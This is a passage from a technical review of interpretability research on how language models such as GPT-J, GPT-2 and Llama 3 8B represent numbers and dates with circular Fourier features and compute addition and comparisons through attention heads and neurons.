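|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task.

In Mistral and Llama 3, Engels and colleagues changed the vector's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The circle can therefore carry the month in the question to later layers. The model need not add on this circle, however, since Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to ordinary numbers and adds those with base-10 circles.

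The points between days on the circle of weekday vectors may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifted Tuesday's vector towards Monday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated descriptions such as "very rainy" shifted the vector about as much. Moving a day's vector halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

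When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the circle in layer 2, later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Later layers could handle seven states with a small lookup table as easily as with a rule about angles.

### Why text produces waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles by how often words appear near each other. They first studied word embeddings, which an older and much simpler kind of model learns from pairs of nearby words alone. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that months $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. What matters is roughly

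$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

which is positive if two months appear together more often than chance would predict. In Wikipedia, this association depends almost entirely on the gap between the months, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. We can then write $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$, where $C$ is the same for gaps in either direction. Multiplying this matrix by a wave that fits a whole number of times, $k$, into the year returns the same wave:

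$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k j}{12}\right) = \lambda_k \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k i}{12}\right).$$

The same holds for sines. The waves are eigenvectors of $M$, and $\lambda_k$ sets their strength. Earlier work had shown that word embeddings learn the strongest eigenvectors of $M$ as their main directions. For months, the strongest is the wave with one cycle per year, whose cosine and sine form a circle. Faster waves add ripples. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports one in the third main direction for months.

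The theory predicts real embeddings well. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) derived the positions of the months from a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The predicted and actual positions in the first four directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months' names.

The circle also remains when Karkada and colleagues delete all the direct associations between months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common near some months than others, and a handful of these seasonal words is enough to put the months in order.

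For sequences that don't return to the start, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can add several of these waves to approximate a straight line, and more waves make the approximation more accurate. A probe that recovers a year or a number's size may therefore be adding up waves, so its success does not show that the model has a separate line for size.

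These results show that a circle in a model's representations is weak evidence of computation. The word embeddings form a circle even though they come from a model that has no feedforward layers and never answers questions about dates. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes inside large language models, which may get these shapes from the same statistics and use them later.

### Spikes without readable digits

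The theory for months does not directly explain why the Fourier spectra of number representations have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every system they examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and word embeddings. The spikes appear even when each number is represented only by its frequency in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

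To see whether the spikes come with a usable code, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read each number's remainder from its embedding. For $T$ possible remainders, they report agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

as a percentage, so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The results for the last digit varied widely:

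| System | Feedforward layers | $\kappa$ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 78 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 77 |
| LSTM with residual connections | no | 39 |
| word2vec | no | 29 |
| LSTM | no | about 0 |
| Token frequencies | no | about 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs that keep a running memory instead of using ordinary attention, as does the older LSTM. Word2vec is a method for learning word embeddings. A score of 85 corresponds to reading about 87% of last digits correctly. Mamba-2, which has no feedforward layers, did almost as well as Gated DeltaNet, so a model does not need these layers for the last digit to be readable from its embeddings.

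The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, although its last digits were unreadable. Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. Sort the numbers into $T$ groups by remainder. Let $S_B$ describe how the group averages spread around the overall average, and $S_W$ how individual numbers spread around the average of their own group. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \ldots, (T-1)/T$. Then

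$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N},$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the spread over all coordinates. According to the first part of the theorem, if $\Phi_T = 0$, all the group averages coincide and no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance. According to the second part, $\Phi_T$ can be as large as we like while the best linear probe is only slightly better than guessing.

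The first part of the theorem holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues trained, but not for every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd ones at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a boundary at zero puts four of the six on the correct side. Logistic regression would not produce this boundary, because when the averages are equal, its best fit on all the numbers gives the input zero weight.

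For the second part, they give an example in which each embedding is a single number:

$$x_n = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor .$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. Let $A = 5$. If $B = 0.03$, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, separate from the other groups, and a linear probe can identify every last digit. If $B = 31$, numbers with different last digits are interleaved along the whole line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each, so it gets about 11% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ moves all ten group averages by the same amount. If $B = 50$, the embedding becomes $5n$, a plain number line, which still has this power at period 10 but no longer has a distinct spike there.

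What a linear probe needs is a direction $v$ along which the averages are far apart compared with the scatter inside each group:

$$\max_{v}\ \frac{v^{\top} S_B\, v}{v^{\top} S_W\, v}.$$

At period 10, this ratio was about 100 times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to its output as in a transformer, made the scatter more even across directions and made part of the code readable.

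A spike therefore doesn't prove that there is a usable code. It is even weaker evidence of a computation, since a list of word counts has spikes without any network. In existing language models, though, the spikes usually come with readable digits. In eight models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, $\kappa$ was above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Some models also had readable remainders for periods that don't fit base 10. For division by 7, $\kappa$ was at chance in Llama 3 8B but reached 84 in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

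### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which information makes the digits readable. In some versions, they limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could process together. In another, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere, which kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection with the words. In the most drastic version, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency.

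| Training text | $\kappa$ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers together | 77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers together | 53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| One number at a time | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers taken from other passages | 29 |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0 |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in every version, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. A readable last digit also requires information about nearby words and numbers. No single source accounts for the whole effect. A model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45, and one whose numbers were no longer connected to the text reached 29.

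The readable code may also help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues further trained two of these models to add six- and nine-digit numbers, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one whose training data had random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from the original text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the code.

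### Learning from addition alone

A model can also learn the code without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, using Llama 3's number tokens. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, the embeddings developed sharp Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and linear probes recovered the remainders almost perfectly. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the spikes varied from run to run and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance.

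The difference comes from carrying. To add 347,658 and 231,794, the model has to add the final tokens, 658 and 794, which makes 1,452. It writes 452 and carries 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the two tokens in one position and $\gamma$ is the carry from the position to the right, the output token is

$$c = (a + b + \gamma) \bmod 1000 .$$

Each position therefore requires modular addition, as in the small networks, and circles with periods that divide 1,000 suit this task. These models use the same vectors for input and output embeddings, so learning to produce the right output token also shapes the input representations. When numbers are single tokens, sums never exceed 999, so nothing wraps around and the task favours no particular period. An experiment with six-digit addition supports this explanation. The code appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most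 numbers were single tokens.

The periods also depend on the base. In a model trained on addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that bases 10 and 15 let the model split the task into two smaller ones, which for base 10 are finding whether a number is odd or even and finding its remainder after division by 5, and that base 16 allows no such split because its only prime factor is 2.

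One of the single-token models nevertheless learned to answer unseen sums after memorising the training examples. Probes could not read last digits from its embeddings, so it must have found a general method that does not start from them. Another run with the same settings but a different random start never learned to answer unseen sums. Probes could not read last digits from its embeddings either, so they could not distinguish the two models.

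## Interventions on hidden states during addition

A model could represent numbers with waves and still add them in some other way. To test whether models use the waves to add, two studies changed the vectors inside a model during addition and checked its answers. The first filtered waves out of the layers' outputs, and the second replaced a number's vector with one calculated from a formula.

### Removing frequencies from GPT-2-XL

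In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They used numbers up to 260 so that every sum was a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly. The size of the dataset matches the number of pairs when order is ignored, so the held-out questions were probably not training questions with the two numbers swapped. A lookup table of the training pairs would have failed on them. But 80% of the questions were in the training set, so most held-out sums had close neighbours there.

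Zhou and colleagues followed the calculation by multiplying the residual stream after each layer by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected them. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on capitals, where a single feedforward layer maps a country to its capital. The gradual convergence on the answer is only weak evidence against lookup, because many partly matching entries spread over several layers could also produce it.

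Zhou and colleagues then applied the output matrix to each layer's own contribution, which gives a score for every candidate answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the feedforward layer in layer 33 promoted all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 promoted numbers that leave the same remainders as the correct answer, 108, when divided by 5 and 10. Most feedforward layers also promoted numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform across the candidates separates these patterns into waves with periods 520, 520/2, 520/3 and so on. The researchers classed the first 49 waves as low-frequency and the rest, with periods of 10.4 or less, as high-frequency.

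Waves with short periods can determine a number's remainder, while those with long periods give its rough size. With only the wave of period 2 kept, the model's answers were still correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, nearly all its answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right ones.

The main experiment removed one group of waves from the outputs of attention, the feedforward layers or both. The filter replaces an output $x$ with the closest vector $y$ that has no effect on the scores at the unwanted frequencies:

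$$\min_y \|y-x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BFWy = 0 .$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix, $F$ is the Fourier transform, and $B$ selects the frequencies to remove. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74%.

| Filtered outputs | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| Feedforward layers | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

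Zhou and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly computes its remainders. When they removed the low frequencies from the feedforward layers, the model's wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct last digit. When they removed the high frequencies from attention, the errors were all smaller than 6.

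The roles of the attention and feedforward layers overlap substantially. Filtering the high frequencies out of the feedforward layers alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but it lowers accuracy from 78% to 27% if they have already been removed from attention. The feedforward layers therefore also carry information about remainders. Attention also contributes to the size estimate, as the conference version of the paper acknowledges, although the preprint attributed that estimate to feedforward layers alone.

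The filter experiment measures changes in the answers, so it largely avoids Fu and colleagues' later objection to relying on Fourier spikes alone.

### The effect of pretrained embeddings

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy on the test set, and neither its embeddings nor its layers' outputs had the usual spikes. All its predictions were within 2 of the right answer, so it had learned to estimate the size of the answer but not to get the last digit right reliably. The feedforward layer in layer 40 alone determined the final prediction.

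The difference was larger for GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained entirely from random weights, it reached only 53.95%. With fixed pretrained token embeddings and everything else trained from random weights, it reached 100% with each of five random starts and learned much faster.

Pretrained embeddings clearly help, but the experiment doesn't show that their waves are responsible. The embeddings also contain information about size, and GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score answers, so they supplied part of the output too. Training on sums alone can also produce spikes in the spectrum, since Fu and colleagues found them in models they trained only on single-token sums.

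The filter results come from one fine-tuned model. The 2024 evidence was less direct for models not fine-tuned on these sums. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. Their layer outputs also had spikes at the same periods. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10 too, but a method that handles each digit separately could produce the same errors.

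### Patching in a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on three models without fine-tuning them. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of their analysis concerns GPT-J because it has plain feedforward layers instead of gated ones.

They tested the helix formula, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To fit it at a given layer, they recorded the residual stream at the first number's token and reduced it to its 100 main directions. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict this reduced vector from nine functions of the number $a$: $a$ itself and a cosine and sine for each period. Finally, they converted the prediction back into a full residual stream vector.

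To see how the test works, take 27 + 48 and run the model on 61 + 48 instead. At the token for 61, the experimenter overwrites the vector with the helix's prediction for 27. If later layers use what the helix describes, the score for 75 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - s_{\text{unpatched}}(a+b),$$

averaged over 100 pairs of questions that the model could answer. Scores work exponentially, so a rise of 7 makes a token about 1,100 times more likely relative to one whose score stays the same.

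For comparison, they patched in the full original vector, its nine main principal components, a fit with only the circles, and a polynomial in $a$. They also repeated the test on five other tasks. The figures for GPT-J come from the layer where each method had its largest effect:

| Task | Full vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
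| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the full vector, compared with 74% for principal components, even though principal components keep part of the number's actual vector while the helix predicts the vector from the number's value. The helix also did better than principal components when fitted on 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

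The straight line adds little, since the circles alone reach 6.83. A circle of period 100 gives the rough size of any number below 100, and in GPT-J the direction for its sine is similar to the line's direction. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the circles than for a separate straight line.

The helix does worse than principal components on three of the six tasks. The equation $x - a = 0$ is especially informative because the model only has to repeat $a$. Every number from 0 to 99 has its own point on the helix, which is enough to identify it, yet the helical fit achieves only 68% of the full vector's effect on this task. Later layers apparently also use something else in the vector, as Levy and Geva's experiments suggested.

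### Four proposed steps

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm, which adds angles:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention.
4. Feedforward layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

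For the second step, patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last token produced 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these heads attend to the two numbers and supply their helices to later layers. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token itself and write the answer's helix directly to the scores. The remaining four do some of both and are the only heads that might help build the sum.

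The five late heads suggest another explanation for the filter results in GPT-2-XL. They depend mainly on earlier feedforward layers, so they pass on a result that those layers have already computed. Zhou and colleagues' filter removes only the part of an output that directly affects the scores. If a feedforward layer wrote the last digit in other directions and an attention head later moved it into directions that do affect them, the remainder would appear to come from attention. The filters may show which components deliver the remainder rather than which compute it. Feucht and colleagues later found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that write waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, so feedforward layers can produce remainders.

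For the third step, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the last token's vector with a helix built from nine functions of $a+b$ alone. At some layers, this restored the answer better than 27 principal components of the actual vector did. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, but the test only concerns the result of the addition, and a lookup table that stored its answers as points on a helix would leave the same vector at the last token.

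To separate the third step from the fourth, they compared two effects of each feedforward layer. The total effect includes everything that later layers do with its output, while the direct effect includes only its own contribution to the scores. Patching eleven of the 28 feedforward layers, all between layers 14 and 27, produced 95% of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for $a+b$ fitted the layers' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passed through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect was direct. This is good evidence that the sum forms in the middle layers and that later layers translate it into an answer.

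### Answers that are off by ten

GPT-J's mistakes give some information about the last step. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 9, which suggests that a failure to carry doesn't explain them.

The researchers suspect that the mistakes arise when the model converts the helix to scores. The strongest wave in the final scores most often had a period of 10, so if the right answer is 75, then 65 and 85 also score well. The scores also tend to fall as the candidates get larger, which would explain why 65 is a more common mistake than 85. A model that combines a last digit with a size estimate makes errors of 10 like these when the estimate is off by more than 5.

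Adding numbers by estimating their size alone would be much less accurate than GPT-J is. The researchers fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along the line. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers propose that the circles correct the errors of an imprecise number line.

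### How far the neuron analysis goes

To find out how feedforward layers build the new helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the neurons in GPT-J. When they held the other neurons at their average activations, the model still answered 80% of the test questions correctly.

For each selected neuron, they examined the input to its nonlinear function, $z = x \cdot k$, where $x$ is the vector that the layer receives and $k$ is the neuron's key. They fitted this input with the same kinds of terms as the helix:

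$$z(a,b) \approx \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right].$$

The coefficients $c$ set the strength of each term, and $d$ shifts each wave. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with these fits, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The neurons' inputs depended mostly on $a$ and $b$ separately in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on $a+b$ in later layers, as the four steps predict.

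These fits describe the neurons' inputs but do not cover the addition itself. The input $z$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, so if $x$ consists of helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, $z$ has the form in the equation for any weights, even random ones. The good fit therefore confirms what $x$ contains. To compute the helix for $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$, the layer also needs products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers' angles on a circle. These products can arise only after the nonlinear function is applied to $z$.

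Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the trigonometric sum formulas, but they could not isolate that computation in the model and say they do not know the exact mechanism.

At least two other mechanisms are compatible with the same inputs. Suppose a neuron reads both numbers equally strongly, with the same shift $\phi$. Then

$$\cos(\alpha+\phi) + \cos(\beta+\phi) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\phi\right).$$

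Yip and colleagues found this kind of input in small networks, where the layer doubles the half-angle by a form of numerical integration. Researchers could look for this method in GPT-J by checking whether each neuron's output wave is shifted twice as much as its input wave.

The feedforward layers could instead use a small lookup table. On the circle of period 10, a neuron could add one wave that peaks when $a$ ends in 7 to another that peaks when $b$ ends in 8. If it fires only when the total is close to its maximum, it acts as the entry for 7 + 8 in a table of digit sums. Its input would still fit the equation. The patching experiments show that GPT-J uses circles when it adds, but they do not show whether its feedforward layers rotate points on those circles or look up pairs of positions.

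The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix for the first number worked well, but the helix for $a+b$ described the last token's vector less well than in GPT-J and Pythia. In a post about the work, Kantamneni writes that models probably combine several algorithms and suggests that Llama's gated layers favour different ones. The gates alone don't explain why Llama would avoid the Clock, because gated neurons are well suited to the multiplication the Clock needs.

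## Experiments on individual neurons

Patching whole vectors shows what a model represents while it adds, but not what each neuron contributes. Other researchers have recorded the activity of single neurons on thousands of prompts and then removed those neurons to see which answers change. In an early study of this kind, the model had to choose a larger number, which is a simpler task than addition.

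### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They used years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, so the model had to complete the sentence with a two-digit token, which should be greater than 32. For a start year $y$, they measured success by

$$\sum_{z>y} p_z - \sum_{z\le y} p_z ,$$

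where $p_z$ is the probability of the end year $z$. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on this measure, where 100% would mean that it never gave an impossible year any probability. It favoured the first 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because few wars in its training text lasted longer.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a component passes along a chosen route. They replaced the component's input with its input from the same sentence when the start year ends in 01. A component that normally promotes years with last two digits above 32 then promotes all years with last two digits above 01, including wrong ones such as 1715.

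The important parts, which form a circuit, were a few attention heads and the last four feedforward layers (8 to 11). The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years after it, layer 11 promotes roughly the next 50, and layer 8 works mainly through the layers above it. The score was still 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received the 01 sentence, but it fell to −36.6% when only the circuit received it.

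Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 had almost no effect when the researchers patched them one at a time. The neurons that did matter each promoted some end years and suppressed others, but none could do the task alone. The formula for a feedforward layer explains why. Neuron $i$ adds

$$a_i(y)\,(v_i \cdot u_z)$$

to the score of end year $z$, where $a_i(y)$ is its activation, $v_i$ its value and $u_z$ the model's output vector for $z$. The start year affects only the activation, so it can strengthen or weaken the neuron's preferences among end years but cannot change their shape. The scores need to rise at 33 after 1732 and at 65 after 1764, and one fixed shape cannot do both.

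An exact step gives every year after the start year the same score and every earlier year a lower one. The layer would need at least 97 neurons to produce exact steps for all 97 start years in the study, because none of the 97 step patterns is a weighted sum of the others. But the ten most important neurons together produced an imperfect step, and adding more made it sharper.

The vectors that enter these layers are arranged in order of the start year, but the neurons may not rely on this number-line arrangement. Removing the two directions that showed the order hardly changed the answers. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear probe could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

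The circuit also works outside its original task. For sentences about a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", the circuit alone recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. However, it also responds to sentences that call for a smaller number. If a war *ended* in 1732 and started in "17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues say the circuit could be a lookup table in which each start year retrieves the years memorised as later, and they place GPT-2 between memorisation and generalisation. GPT-2 could easily store a table for fewer than a hundred start years, so its correct answers do little to distinguish the two accounts.

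### Learned features for the same task

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, also studied layer 10, using a *transcoder*, a wider layer trained to imitate the original while using only a few of its units, called features, at a time. They tested the model with only the features whose activations varied most across 100 start years, then with only the neurons that varied most. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. The features fired for start years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed.

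This result is similar to the one for neurons but involves fewer components. The comparison may underrate neurons, though, because the neurons that vary most are not always the ones that matter most. In their experiments on verbs, Arora and colleagues found that a better way of ranking units closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* selects the features that most influence the model's prediction for one sentence, with the start year 1711, then examines them for about 100 start years. Some promote large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so they can favour 62 even after 90. One feature affects the scores only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only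 for 11. Other features promote multiples of 5, or even numbers after odd start years, neither of which helps with the task.

Goodfire notes that the narrowest features look like special-case lookups. This resemblance is weak evidence that GPT-2 itself contains a table, because selecting features using a single start year favours those specific to that year. Training a transcoder to use few features at a time may also encourage narrow ones. The same computation can look like a few broad ranges or a list of special cases, depending on the tool used to analyse it.

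### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues extended the study of neurons to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Most of their results are for Llama 3 8B, which they tested on problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit into one token. The model got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. To find the arithmetic circuit, they used only problems that the model answered correctly.

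They replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability moved from 158 to 38. Most feedforward layers mattered, but few attention heads did. They then kept the important components and set the rest to their average activations. Let $s$ be the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

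$$\frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{none}}} ,$$

where $s_{\text{none}}$ is the value with every component set to its average. It was 0.96 on average, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads and the other operations six each.

Faithfulness is a ratio of scores, so a value of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. If the correct answer, 158, scores 19 and 168 scores 20, the ratio is 0.95, but the model answers 168.

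The model uses the same three attention heads for all four operations. One copies the first number to the equals sign, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. When Nikankin and colleagues stopped these tokens from receiving information from earlier ones, the circuit worked as well as before. The heads therefore copy information about each token separately, and the model combines the two numbers only at the equals sign.

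The first feedforward layer acts earlier, at the number tokens. No important head has moved information between the numbers by then, so the layer's neurons respond to one number at a time. One neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8. About 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this layer adds numerical detail to each token's embedding for later layers to use. As with Pythia's first feedforward layer, a table with one row per token could supply the same detail.

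Linear probes at the equals sign could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched the last 16 layers for the neurons that produce it. They patched each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by effect. The top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough for high faithfulness when all the others in these layers were kept at their averages. The study's reported overlap implies that any two operations share about 70% of these neurons on average, so changing a neuron to correct subtraction could easily affect addition.

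### Assigning a neuron to a heuristic type

Nikankin and colleagues treated each neuron as a key and a value, and plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. In subtraction, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires when the result is between 150 and 180, and its value promotes numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the score of 158 a little. From such plots, the researchers defined five types of heuristic:

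| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Differences from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has given digits | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are equal | Subtraction, where the neuron promotes 0 |
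| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure then checked every important neuron against many versions of these types. For the neuron in layer 24 and the range from 150 to 180, it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every subtraction of numbers up to 300 with a result of at least 0. There are 45,451 of them.
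2. Multiply the neuron's value by the model's output matrix to find how it affects the score of each number.
3. For each subtraction, multiply the activation by the effect on the right answer. For 226 − 68, this is the activation on that problem times the effect on 158.
4. List all the subtractions that fit the heuristic. There are 4,216 with results from 150 to 180.
5. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest products and find what share of them is on the list.
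6. Assign the neuron to the heuristic if the share is at least 60%.

For heuristics that concern only the numbers in the question, such as an even first number, the procedure skips steps 2 and 3 and uses only the activations. The researchers found that neurons matching these heuristics often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. A neuron can belong to several types. For each operation, the procedure assigned at least one type to 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

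The 60% threshold is much easier to reach for some heuristics than for others. Only 9% of the subtractions have results from 150 to 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 9% for that range. But about half of the first numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50% for "even first number", and a slight preference would put it over the threshold. The procedure also has many chances to find a match, since the remainders alone give 83 possible patterns for each number and 83 for the result.

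A few heuristics together can pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If other neurons promote numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and neurons for a remainder of 4 after division by 7 would narrow these to 158. The model then doesn't need to store the answer to 226 − 68, and each neuron helps with thousands of other problems.

The types describe when a neuron fires, but not how it gets the information to do so. A neuron can detect that the difference between two numbers lies between 150 and 180 by comparing their sizes. To detect that the difference ends in 8, it needs information that depends jointly on the last digits of both numbers, so this neuron or an earlier one has to do part of the subtraction. Since probes can read the answer from layer 16 onwards, many neurons in the last few layers may respond to a result that earlier layers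 have worked out. Their types would then describe how the model turns that result into a token. Whether these are the same neurons that write periodic waves is a separate question.

### Removing heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristic types with two ablation experiments. In one, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, then gave the model 100 problems that fitted the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It fell less on the others, as expected if the neurons were labelled correctly.

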